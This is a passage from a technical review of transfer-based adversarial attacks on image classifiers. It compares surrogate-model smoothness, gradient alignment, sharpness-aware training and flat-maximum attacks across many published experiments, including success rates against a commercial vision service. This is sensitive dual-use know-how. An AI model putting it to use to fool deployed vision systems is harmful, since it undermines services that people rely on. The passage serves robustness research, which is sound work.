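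Wu and Zhu gave each attack 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, and the smoothed attack took 5 steps with 20 noisy copies of the image at each. In these 2020 tests, smoothing raised the transfer rate for all 20 surrogate–target pairs. The rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. The ordinary attack's larger number of steps doesn't explain its lower rates, because its rates were lower still with 5 steps on the two pairs tested that way.

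The surrogate's weights stayed the same, so its accuracy, training time and learned features can't explain the gain. However, its averaged gradient kept getting more aligned with the target's gradient, as measured by the cosine between them, as the number of noisy copies increased.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the surrogate and the target share a part of the gradient that accounts for 5% of its squared length in each network. The rest is private to each network, and in the surrogate it changes completely from one noisy copy to the next. The cosine between the two raw gradients is then 0.05. Averaging over $m$ copies keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the surrogate's private part by $m$, so the cosine becomes

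$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05 + 0.95/m}}.$$

With 20 copies it is 0.16, and it cannot exceed 0.22. In the experiments too, the gain in transfer began to level off at around 30 copies.

Wu and Zhu also separated ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged part and a perpendicular remainder, then mapped the predicted labels along both. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. DenseNet-121 was somewhat sensitive to the averaged direction but hardly responded to the remainder. Smoothing therefore seems to help at least partly by removing the components of the gradient that the target doesn't share. This experiment can't show whether smoothness also matters when alignment stays the same.

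### Surrogates from early in training

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, looked for smoother surrogates among networks that hadn't finished training. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, saved the weights after every epoch, and used the saved networks as surrogates to attack separately trained targets. They ran I-FGSM (PGD without the random start) for 20 steps with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

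Surrogates from earlier in training were far more effective than fully trained ones. In these 2020 tests, adversarial examples from a fully trained ResNet18 reduced a separately trained ResNet18's accuracy to 22.4%, while examples from the best earlier epoch reduced it to 2.2%. The figures for a GoogLeNet target were 35.4% and 5.6%. The best epoch was the same for every target under all but one of the attacks, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models in place of the target.

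On ImageNet, with momentum added to the attack, the gains from using surrogates from early in training were mostly smaller. Attacks made with an early DenseNet121 reduced a ResNet18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for attacks made with the fully trained DenseNet121. Early MobileNetV2 surrogates did no better than fully trained ones.

To explain the pattern, Miller and Vosoughi measured how well each saved CIFAR-10 surrogate's gradients aligned with each target's at clean test images. They also estimated each surrogate's curvature at test images, using the finite-difference method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

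Higher alignment correlated with lower target accuracy after the attack in all 25 surrogate–target pairs, with coefficients from −0.53 to −0.99. Alignment jumped after epoch 30, just as transfer improved, but in many cases it stayed high while transfer later got worse, so alignment alone didn't account for when transfer improved and declined. Curvature fits the later decline better. In four of the five architectures, it had a local minimum at the best epoch for transfer and was much higher by the end of training. MobileNetV2 had no such minimum, and it also gained least from stopping early.

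A regression on alignment, its square, curvature and a separate constant for each surrogate architecture explained 68% of the variation in target accuracy. Part of that 68% comes from the constants, which capture average differences between architectures. Both alignment and curvature were highly significant, but the p-values are probably too small, because networks saved a few epochs apart in one training run are not independent observations.

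Tests of momentum more directly support the idea of private peaks, which exist only in the surrogate's loss. Momentum carries an attack past small local peaks, so it should help most on surrogates with a rough loss surface. Miller and Vosoughi found that the advantage of momentum over plain I-FGSM grew with the surrogate's curvature (average correlation 0.86).

These comparisons still don't isolate smoothness. An early surrogate also has a higher validation loss and may use different features. Its scores may be on a different scale, which can change the curvature of the loss without changing how it classifies any image. The effect was also absent between two adversarially trained ResNet18s, with about 80% accuracy on clean images and 41% under a 20-step attack.

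Later experiments ruled out training time as the main cause. In *Going Further* (2023), Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. In every run, transfer peaked just after the cut, although the peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. Miller and Vosoughi had seen a related pattern in 2020, when transfer rose and fell with a cyclical learning rate. They found a much weaker effect with Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight.

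Gubri and colleagues also tested an explanation other researchers had proposed, that networks first learn robust features, patterns that still predict the label when an attacker alters the image, and only later learn fragile ones. If so, a surrogate trained on data with mostly fragile features should transfer better the longer it trains. But in the 2023 experiments, transfer peaked and then declined at about the same epochs whether the training data contained mostly robust features, mostly fragile ones or the usual mixture. The same early surrogates were also best against targets trained on either kind of data. This is good evidence against a simple shift from robust to fragile features, but it doesn't rule out other changes in what the network learns.

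### Flatness in weight space

Gubri and colleagues' own explanation relies on a different kind of smoothness, flatness in weight space. The loss depends on both the image $x$ and the network's weights $\theta$. The plots in earlier sections hold $\theta$ fixed and vary $x$, so they show smoothness in input space. Flatness in weight space means that the loss changes little when $\theta$ varies and $x$ is fixed. Two measures of weight-space sharpness, the largest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\theta$, dropped abruptly at each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. As training went on, sharpness slowly rose and transfer fell.

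To change weight-space flatness deliberately, they used sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which trains the network to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta + u).$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, and $\rho$ sets how far the weights may move. The best $\rho$ for transfer was 0.3, six times the value usually chosen for accuracy.

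The table gives their 2023 results for ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 4/255, averaged over ten targets. The slightly robust surrogates were trained adversarially with a very small budget, a method that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed in 2021.

| Surrogate training | Transfer on ImageNet (%) | Transfer on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 |
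| Slightly robust | 49.7 | 62.5 |
| SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ | 48.8 | 85.5 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain SAM's gain, since an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained with the large $\rho$ had 67.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. Regularisation in general doesn't explain it either, since stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced transfer. But SAM changes the whole course of training, so the network may learn different features as well as having a flatter loss.

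An earlier paper, *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), took a fully trained ResNet-50, trained it for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, and saved its weights four times per epoch. The LGV attack uses a different saved copy at each step, and it raised transfer to another ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 95.4%.

That gain combines flatness with the benefit of attacking many networks. A single network whose weights are the average of all the saved copies helps separate the two. It reached 84.9% against the other ResNet-50, so most of the gain didn't depend on having several surrogates. Against Inception v3, the original network reached 5.3%, the averaged one 12.2% and the full set of copies 25.3%, so variety seems to matter more when the architectures differ. Adding random noise to the original weights also raised transfer to the other ResNet-50, to 60.6%, but adding it to the input gradients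 didn't help.

The two kinds of flatness have a mathematical connection. A network's first layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W$. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the layer's output by $W\delta$, and the following change to the weights has exactly the same effect:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{since} \quad (W + \Delta W)\,x = W(x + \delta).$$

The size of $\Delta W$ is $\|W\delta\|_2 / \|x\|_2$. If the loss on this image stays low for every weight change of that size, it also stays low when the image moves by $\delta$. But $\Delta W$ is different for each image, while SAM uses one weight change at a time and measures its effect on the loss averaged over many images. A network can be flat in SAM's sense and still have a sharply curved loss around individual images, so a loss plot around clean images can't replace a measurement in weight space.

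### Smoothness and alignment in conflict

The success of slightly robust surrogates was puzzling because more adversarial training doesn't keep improving them. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a range of adversarial training budgets. On both datasets, transfer to ordinary targets improved at small budgets, then declined as the budget grew large.

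Their explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss smoother but weakens gradient alignment. They measured smoothness by the average largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the loss's Hessian with respect to the pixels. A smaller $\lambda$ means a smoother loss. If the clean image were at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there would be zero, and the worst change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ would raise the loss by about

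$$\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss after the attack, so it penalises $\lambda$ in proportion to the square of the budget. Away from a minimum, it also penalises slope, because the gradient adds as much as $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ to the rise in loss. In the 2023 measurements, $\lambda$ fell steeply at small budgets and then changed little, while alignment with ordinary targets decreased gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with only a slight drop in alignment, and increasing the budget further mostly reduces alignment.

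Zhang and colleagues suspect that alignment falls because adversarial training replaces the usual images with altered ones, so the surrogate and the target learn from different data. To test this in 2023, they altered the training data in other ways. The average cosine between an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141. It fell to 0.103 when the surrogate's training images had patches blanked out, to 0.047 with label smoothing, and to about 0.035 when training blended pairs of images and their labels.

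Label smoothing is the clearest evidence that a smoother loss is not enough to improve transfer. It lowered $\lambda$ at every strength on both datasets, but always reduced transfer. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks made on an ordinary surrogate fooled VGG16 on 71.4% of images, compared with 45% to 47% for the label-smoothed surrogates in the main comparison.

### Smoother with the same alignment

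Other surrogates in the same study come closer to changing only smoothness. The table shows 2023 results for ResNet18 surrogates attacking an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. One method penalises the size of the loss gradient at each training image, and another penalises the gradients of the logits. Both penalties act in input space, whereas SAM acts in weight space.

| Surrogate training | Clean accuracy (%) | Gradient alignment | Transfer at 4/255 (%) | Transfer at 8/255 (%) | Transfer at 16/255 (%) |
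|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 92.8 | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 94.5 | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 98.3 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 99.7 |
| SAM and logit-gradient penalty | 95.2 | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The loss-gradient penalty left alignment almost unchanged and slightly reduced accuracy, but transfer at 8/255 rose by 22 percentage points. The surrogate's loss was much smoother, so this is the best evidence here that smoothness helps beyond its effect on alignment at the clean image. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty may also have changed the network's features. Two surrogates with equal alignment at the clean image can also differ in alignment further along the attack's path. This may be how smoothness helps, since the gradient changes direction more slowly on a smooth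 loss.

If smoothness helps transfer by keeping the gradient's direction steady, it should matter less at small perturbation budgets, where the direction changes little anyway. Results against DenseNet121 fit this, as the loss-gradient penalty reduced transfer from 70.7% to 63.7% at 4/255 but raised it from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255.

The correlations across all of the study's surrogates show the same trend. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, alignment alone explained 85% of the variation in transfer at 4/255, 77% at 8/255 and 67% at 16/255, based on the squared correlation. Adding smoothness to the regression raised these shares to 92%, 91% and 89%, so its extra contribution grew from 6 to 23 percentage points. For DenseNet121, it grew from 11 to 42 points. Three of the four ImageNette targets showed a similar increase. The surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself correlated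 only weakly with transfer, although all of the surrogates were accurate and easy to fool.

Smoothness still doesn't reliably predict which surrogate transfers better. The two input-space penalties made the loss much smoother than SAM did, but SAM transferred better in nearly all of the CIFAR-10 comparisons. On ImageNette the order was usually reversed. At 8/255 against VGG16, the transfer success rate was 58.7% for SAM, 62.5% for the loss-gradient penalty and 68.5% for the logit-gradient penalty. SAM's main advantage may be that it brought the surrogate's gradients closer to those of networks trained by each of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM network behaves like an average over many networks, but call this speculative. Combining SAM with an input-space penalty usually transferred best.

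### Earlier conclusions in dispute

These results conflict with several earlier claims. Demontis and colleagues, for example, concluded that strongly regularised surrogates, which tend to be smoother, transfer better on average. Adversarial training with a large budget and the CIFAR-10 comparison between SAM and the input-space penalties are exceptions.

A surrogate that generalises better to new images does not necessarily transfer better, contrary to another claim. In a 2023 experiment, a surrogate was trained with the strongest version of CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. This raised its test accuracy from 94.4% to 95.9% but lowered its transfer rate to VGG16 from 71.4% to 15.7%, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

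Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Mao and colleagues, who found no strong link between these training methods and success against commercial vision services. On Alibaba's service in 2023, with a budget of 8/255, examples from an ordinary ImageNette surrogate succeeded 18.6% of the time, compared with 35.0% for a surrogate with mild adversarial training and 15.6% for one with strong adversarial training. At 16/255, even the surrogate with strong adversarial training did better than the ordinary one, succeeding 60.0% of the time compared with 52.2%. Lost alignment therefore seems to matter less, relative to the gain in smoothness, when the budget is larger.

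The disagreement with Gubri and colleagues is about LGV. Applying LGV to a SAM surrogate, with ordinary training for the extra epochs, reduced transfer to ResNet50 at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 from 76.8% to 70.8%. Using SAM for the extra epochs too raised transfer to 81.5%. A wide spread of weights is therefore not enough to improve transfer if the extra training leads away from a good surrogate.

The best surrogate also depends on how the target was trained. Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained VGG16 using several ResNet18 surrogates. Attacks made with an ordinarily trained surrogate fooled the target on 22.5% of images, compared with 47.1% for a surrogate trained with both SAM and the logit-gradient penalty, and 69.6% for one given the same adversarial training as the target.

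Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained surrogates beat an ordinary one on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. A trade-off between smoothness and alignment may also help explain this, though the two tests used different data, networks and budgets.

### Surrogates that imitate another model

A surrogate can also become smoother by learning from another network. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an ImageNet surrogate for one epoch to reproduce the class probabilities of a second network, which they call the witness. The attacker needs no access to the target, because the witness is a separate network.

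In a 2023 experiment with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet18 witness raised a ResNet50 surrogate's transfer rate to DenseNet121 from 50.6% to 78.5%. The average length of the surrogate's loss gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032 at clean images and from 0.453 to 0.171 at adversarial ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the witness's probabilities, which are less extreme than ordinary labels and so keep the surrogate from becoming overconfident. But gradient length is only an indirect measure of smoothness, because it also depends on the scale of the surrogate's scores.

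The extra epoch changed the features the surrogate had learned as well as the smoothness of its loss. The surrogate's adversarial examples contained more low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image. Ma and colleagues associate these patterns with features that many networks share.

Results with different witnesses suggest that features matter a great deal. When the witness was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the same ResNet50's transfer to DenseNet121 fell from 50.6% to 37.8%. (Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, while convolutional networks, which include ResNets and most older image networks, apply small filters across the whole image.) A transformer's probabilities are also softer than ordinary labels, so this witness should have helped if softer labels were enough to improve transfer. Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings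 that transformers and convolutional networks learn very different features, and suggest that it may be easier to align a transformer with a convolutional network than the other way round.

Transformers benefited as surrogates. After ViT-B/16 learned from ViT-T/16, a smaller transformer, its transfer rate rose from 44.6% to 89.6% on the medium-sized ViT-S/16, but only from 22.0% to 33.3% on DenseNet121. A DenseNet121 witness, trained separately from the target, raised the DenseNet121 rate to 39.6%.

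In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared two published versions of ViT-B/16, one trained with SAM. At a budget of 16/255, the average transfer rate over six ordinary and adversarially trained targets was 38.9% for the standard version and 60.6% for the SAM version, even though the SAM version was less accurate on clean images (80.2% compared with 84.5%). But the standard version had first trained on a larger dataset and then on blended and distorted images, while the SAM version had trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. Zhang and colleagues report that blending images harms alignment, so the training data may explain as much of the gap as SAM does. Separating the two effects would require training both versions on the same images, with SAM as the only difference.

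## Flatness around the adversarial example compared with flatness around the clean image

Much recent work on transfer plots the surrogate's loss around the finished adversarial example instead of the clean image, and measures how far the loss falls as the image moves away from that example. The idea comes from training, where networks in flat regions of weight space often do better on new data. An attack raises the loss instead of lowering it, so the matching region is a broad plateau of high loss, or flat maximum.

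### Two curves with opposite flatness

Suppose an attack moves an image 8 grey levels in a straight line, and let $a$ be the distance travelled. The surrogate's loss might follow either of these curves:

$$A(a) = 3\,(1 - e^{-a}), \qquad B(a) = 3\,e^{-|a-8|}.$$

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the clean image, per grey level | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| Loss at the adversarial example | 3.0 | 3.0 |
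| Slope just before the adversarial example | 0.001 | 3.0 |
| Loss at the same point if the curve moves one grey level to the right | 3.0 | 1.1 |

A looks steep and B looks almost flat on a plot around the clean image, but the reverse is true on a plot around the adversarial example.

The argument for flat maxima is based on treating the target's loss curve as a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the target's curve is A shifted by one grey level, the loss at the adversarial example is still 3.0, which guarantees an error in a ten-class network. If the target's curve is B shifted by the same amount, the loss drops to 1.1 and the target may classify the image correctly.

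Real targets may also differ from the surrogate by responding to different pixels, in which case the width of the surrogate's plateau doesn't affect transfer. An adversarial example can also transfer perfectly even where the loss is steep. In the earlier logistic model, the loss is much steeper at the FGSM example than at the clean image, as in curve B, but the example still fools the copy of the model whose scores are ten times as large.

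A plot of the loss along the line from the clean image through the adversarial example and some way beyond shows both places at once. A separate plot centred on the example should include the direction opposite to the sign of the gradient at that point. Published surfaces often use two random directions instead, which can make a sharp peak look like a plateau. On the 299 by 299 colour images used in most of the tests below, if the gradient were roughly Gaussian, the loss would be about 410 times as steep in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign as in a typical random direction.

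### Flatness by loss and by gradient

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, define flatness at an adversarial example $x'$ in two ways, by loss values and by gradients:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{\|u\| \le \xi}\left[L(x', y) - L(x'+u, y)\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \max_{\|u\| \le \xi} \|\nabla_x L(x'+u, y)\|_2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, and smaller values of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ mean a flatter loss. If the radius is a Euclidean distance, $\Psi_0$ can't exceed $\Psi_1$, because the loss can't fall by more than the steepest slope times the distance. But a small $\Psi_0$ doesn't guarantee a small $\Psi_1$. For example, a loss of $3 + 0.01\sin(20\pi a)$ never varies by more than 0.02, but its slope reaches 0.63 per grey level.

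Neither measure accounts for how high the loss is. A clean image that the network classifies very confidently may count as flat on both, so an attack also has to raise the loss. RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation), a 2022 attack, does this by maximising the lowest loss in the neighbourhood of the adversarial example.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, used gradients instead. Their hypothesis compares two adversarial examples made from the same image, and predicts that the one with the smaller maximum gradient nearby will probably transfer better. To test it, they added a penalty to the attack's objective:

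$$\max_{x'}\left[L(x', y) - \lambda \max_{\|u\| \le \zeta}\|\nabla_x L(x'+u, y)\|_2\right].$$

Finding the largest nearby gradient takes too much computation, so the penalty uses the gradient at one random nearby point. In 2023 tests with an Inception v3 surrogate, the penalty raised the average success rate on seven other networks by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for I-FGSM with momentum. The full attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), samples 20 nearby points at each step. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it fooled Inception v4 on 90.6% of images, compared with 84.5% for RAP and 51.0% for I-FGSM with momentum.

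Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, measured flatness and transfer for nine attacks on 100 images. They took 100 random points around each adversarial example and calculated the standard deviation of the loss and the average slope, which is the change in loss divided by the Euclidean distance from the example. The table gives their results for five of the attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI is I-FGSM with momentum, EMI also uses gradients from points along the previous direction of travel, and NCS (neighbourhood conditional sampling) is their own attack.

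| Attack | Average slope | Standard deviation | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.440 | 0.4084 | 58.3 |
| EMI | 0.369 | 0.3946 | 79.1 |
| RAP | 0.065 | 0.3939 | 79.6 |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.3940 | 89.4 |
| NCS | 0.063 | 0.3937 | 94.0 |

Across all nine attacks, flatter examples tended to transfer better. The rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 for this surrogate and −0.87 for Inception v3. Qiu and colleagues report stronger correlations for the standard deviation, −0.92 and −1, but the values in their table give −0.88 and −0.95. Like Ge and colleagues, they acknowledged that no theory yet explained the link between flatness and transfer.

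### Attacks that flatness ranks wrongly

Slope correlates strongly with transfer rate over the nine attacks, but it can still be badly misleading when comparing any two of them. EMI and RAP have almost the same transfer rate, although RAP's slope is less than a fifth of EMI's. RAP also has a lower slope than PGN, but its transfer rate is about 10 points lower. The pattern is much the same with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

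The two measures also give different estimates of how much flatter one attack is than another. From MI to NCS, the slope falls by a factor of seven but the standard deviation falls by less than 4%. In a small enough neighbourhood, both should be proportional to the length of the gradient $g$, so they should fall by about the same factor. If each pixel moves by a random amount between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, the standard deviation of the loss is about $\xi\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$. (The version in Qiu and colleagues is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, because it treats every random move as parallel to the gradient.) Either the loss is far from linear within their neighbourhood, or the standard deviations include some other variation, such as differences between images.

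The ranking of the attacks also differs between studies. In 2024, examples made on Inception v3 with NCS, the flattest attack, fooled six other networks 89% of the time on average, compared with 87% for PGN. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with the same surrogate, budget and target architectures, NCS averaged 79% and PGN 87%.

Slopes and standard deviations also depend on the scale of a network's scores, which a measure based on predicted labels avoids. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) slide the perturbation over the clean image by up to $k$ pixels horizontally and vertically. The perturbation's local invariance is the share of positions (121 when $k = 5$) at which it still fools the surrogate. Attacks with higher local invariance on ResNet-50 generally had higher average success rates across nine networks.

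Local invariance is only loosely related to flatness, though. Shifting a perturbation by one pixel can change a pixel value by as much as $2\varepsilon$, and patterns that vary slowly across the image should keep more of their effect after the shift than fine ones. A high invariance score may therefore result from the kind of pattern the attack produces, even if the loss around the adversarial example is not flat.

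### Flat peaks or averaged gradients

Attacks that seek flat regions usually also average gradients over a wide area, and this averaging could improve transfer by itself, as it did for Wu and Zhu. PGN, for example, samples points at which each pixel may differ from the adversarial example by up to 48/255, three times the perturbation budget, so the clean image lies within the sampling range.

At each sampled point, PGN computes a gradient $g'$, takes a small step downhill, computes a second gradient $g^*$, and uses the mixture $(1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*$. With $\delta = 0$, the attack would only average gradients over the neighbourhood. Ge and colleagues found that transfer improved as $\delta$ increased to 0.5, so the penalty seems to improve transfer more than averaging alone.

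The evidence from NCS is weaker. Its objective is the mean loss over the sampled points minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of those losses, and the best $\lambda$ was the step size divided by the number of steps. With the published settings, $\lambda$ is about 0.0006, so a standard deviation of 0.4 lowers the objective by only 0.00025. The attack's success is therefore hardly evidence for penalising variation in the loss. NCS also moves each sampled point in a direction that should lower the objective before it computes the gradient there, and this step may well favour flat regions.

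A cleaner test would compare adversarial examples that differ in flatness but have the same loss on the surrogate and the same gradient alignment with the target.

### Lower peaks and deceptive flatness

Seeking flatness can also lower the maximum loss an attack reaches. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the loss surfaces that different attacks produce in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. PGN's surface was flatter than the one from random sampling alone, but its maximum was lower. If an adversarial example has a lower loss on the surrogate, a smaller drop in loss on another model is enough to make the attack fail.

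Niu and colleagues blame the random sampling because its gradients don't point consistently towards the highest part of a flat region. In their own attack, each new sample lies in the gradient-sign direction of the previous sample, at a random distance for each pixel. The resulting surface was still flat but had a higher peak than PGN's.

The gradient penalty may be part of the cause. In the logistic model, the slope is 132 where the loss is 1.97 and 77 where the loss is 0.70, so the penalty favours the weaker example.

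Zhang and colleagues describe another problem, which they call deceptive flatness. An attack that minimises gradients settles on a small flat patch with sharp changes in loss close by. Since $\Psi_1$ depends on the largest gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood, this can happen only if the attack misses the sharp part. A small radius, or a few samples that happen to miss it, would be enough.

To address this, the AFA attack penalises a mixture of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$. With exact values and Euclidean distances, a small $\Psi_1$ already guarantees a small $\Psi_0$, so the mixture can help only because the attack estimates both from a few points. AFA fooled the same six networks 92% of the time on average, five percentage points more than PGN.

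That gain doesn't establish that the flatness terms work. In its first form, AFA performed much worse, and the researchers improved it by adding the gradients from three nearby points. The final update direction at each sampled point is

$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \lambda_f\left[\beta\,(g_1 - g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3 - g_2)\right],$$

where $g_0$ is the gradient at the sampled point, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the gradients at the nearby points, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The published settings make $\lambda_f$ about 0.003. The update is therefore almost exactly the sum of the four gradients, and the flatness terms in the brackets contribute very little. AFA also computes 800 gradients per image, compared with 400 for PGN.

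### Bounds on transfer

Two papers from 2025 give upper bounds on a transferred example's attack loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues bound the target's average attack loss near the adversarial example by the sum of three quantities: the surrogate's attack loss at the example, the mixture of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$, and the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood. A flatter loss surface around the adversarial example reduces the second quantity but not the third.

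Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, consider a whole population of possible targets. Let $R_T(x')$ be the average attack loss over that population and $R_S(x')$ the average over the attacker's $K$ surrogates. With high probability,

$$R_T(x') \le R_S(x') + \left[\max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} R_S(x'+u) - R_S(x')\right] + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + e_K.$$

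| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $R_S(x')$ | Average attack loss on the surrogates | A stronger attack on the surrogates |
| The difference in brackets | Sharpness, the largest rise in attack loss within distance $\rho$ | A flatter region |
| $D/c_1$ | How differently targets and surrogates respond to examples that work on the surrogates | Surrogates that resemble the targets more |
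| $c_2 r$ | An allowance for imperfect examples, where $r$ is the highest average attack loss that still counts as working | A stricter limit $r$ |
| $e_K$ | Statistical error from having only $K$ surrogates | More surrogates |

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how one measures the difference between the two populations of models. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap between the targets' and surrogates' average attack losses, over all examples that work on the surrogates. The step from surrogates to targets then holds almost by definition, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$.

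The bound can still show when flatness matters. Suppose the surrogates' attack loss is 0.05, the sharpness is 0.10 and the statistical error is negligible. If $D$ is 0.50, removing all the sharpness lowers the bound only from 0.65 to 0.55. If $D$ is 0.05, it halves the bound, from 0.20 to 0.10. However, an attacker can't measure $D$ without the targets, and lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the actual attack loss.

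Zheng and colleagues conclude that low sharpness is "insufficient" by itself, so they first widen the range of surrogates. They fine-tuned five ImageNet networks for 40 epochs each and saved a copy after every epoch, which gave 200 surrogates. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, some trained normally and some adversarially. The theory assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently, but copies from the same training run are not independent. Their attack, DRAP, uses one surrogate at a time. For each one, it finds a point near the current adversarial example where the attack does worse, then uses the gradient there to update the example.

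With a budget of 4/255, DRAP's average success rate on 31 targets was 46.1% with the sharpness penalty and 43.6% without it. The penalty added 6.3 points against ordinarily trained transformers and related networks, 2.5 points against ordinary convolutional networks, and less than 1 point against adversarially trained networks of either kind. It added 1.1 to 2.2 points when the researchers combined DRAP with three methods that transform the image during the attack.

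The choice of surrogates seems to have mattered more. I-FGSM with momentum reached 30.1% using only the five original networks, 13.5 points below DRAP without its sharpness penalty. Part of that difference may come from the number of steps, since DRAP took 200 and the momentum attack took the 10 its inventors recommend.

Seeking flatness didn't reliably help on the five original networks. RAP reached 25.4%, better than plain I-FGSM at 22.2% but worse than I-FGSM with momentum. Adding RAP to SIA, an attack that transforms different parts of the image at random, lowered SIA's average from 45.1% to 41.5%.

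Results on the larger set of surrogates also depended on how the attack searched for flatness. Zheng and colleagues tried a version that, like RAP, used one worst-case point for all the surrogates. It averaged 43.9%, about the same as DRAP without a sharpness penalty, but it did 10.7 points better against ordinary transformers and related networks and 4 to 6 points worse against adversarially trained targets. This version also updated the image using all the surrogates at once, which may explain part of the difference.
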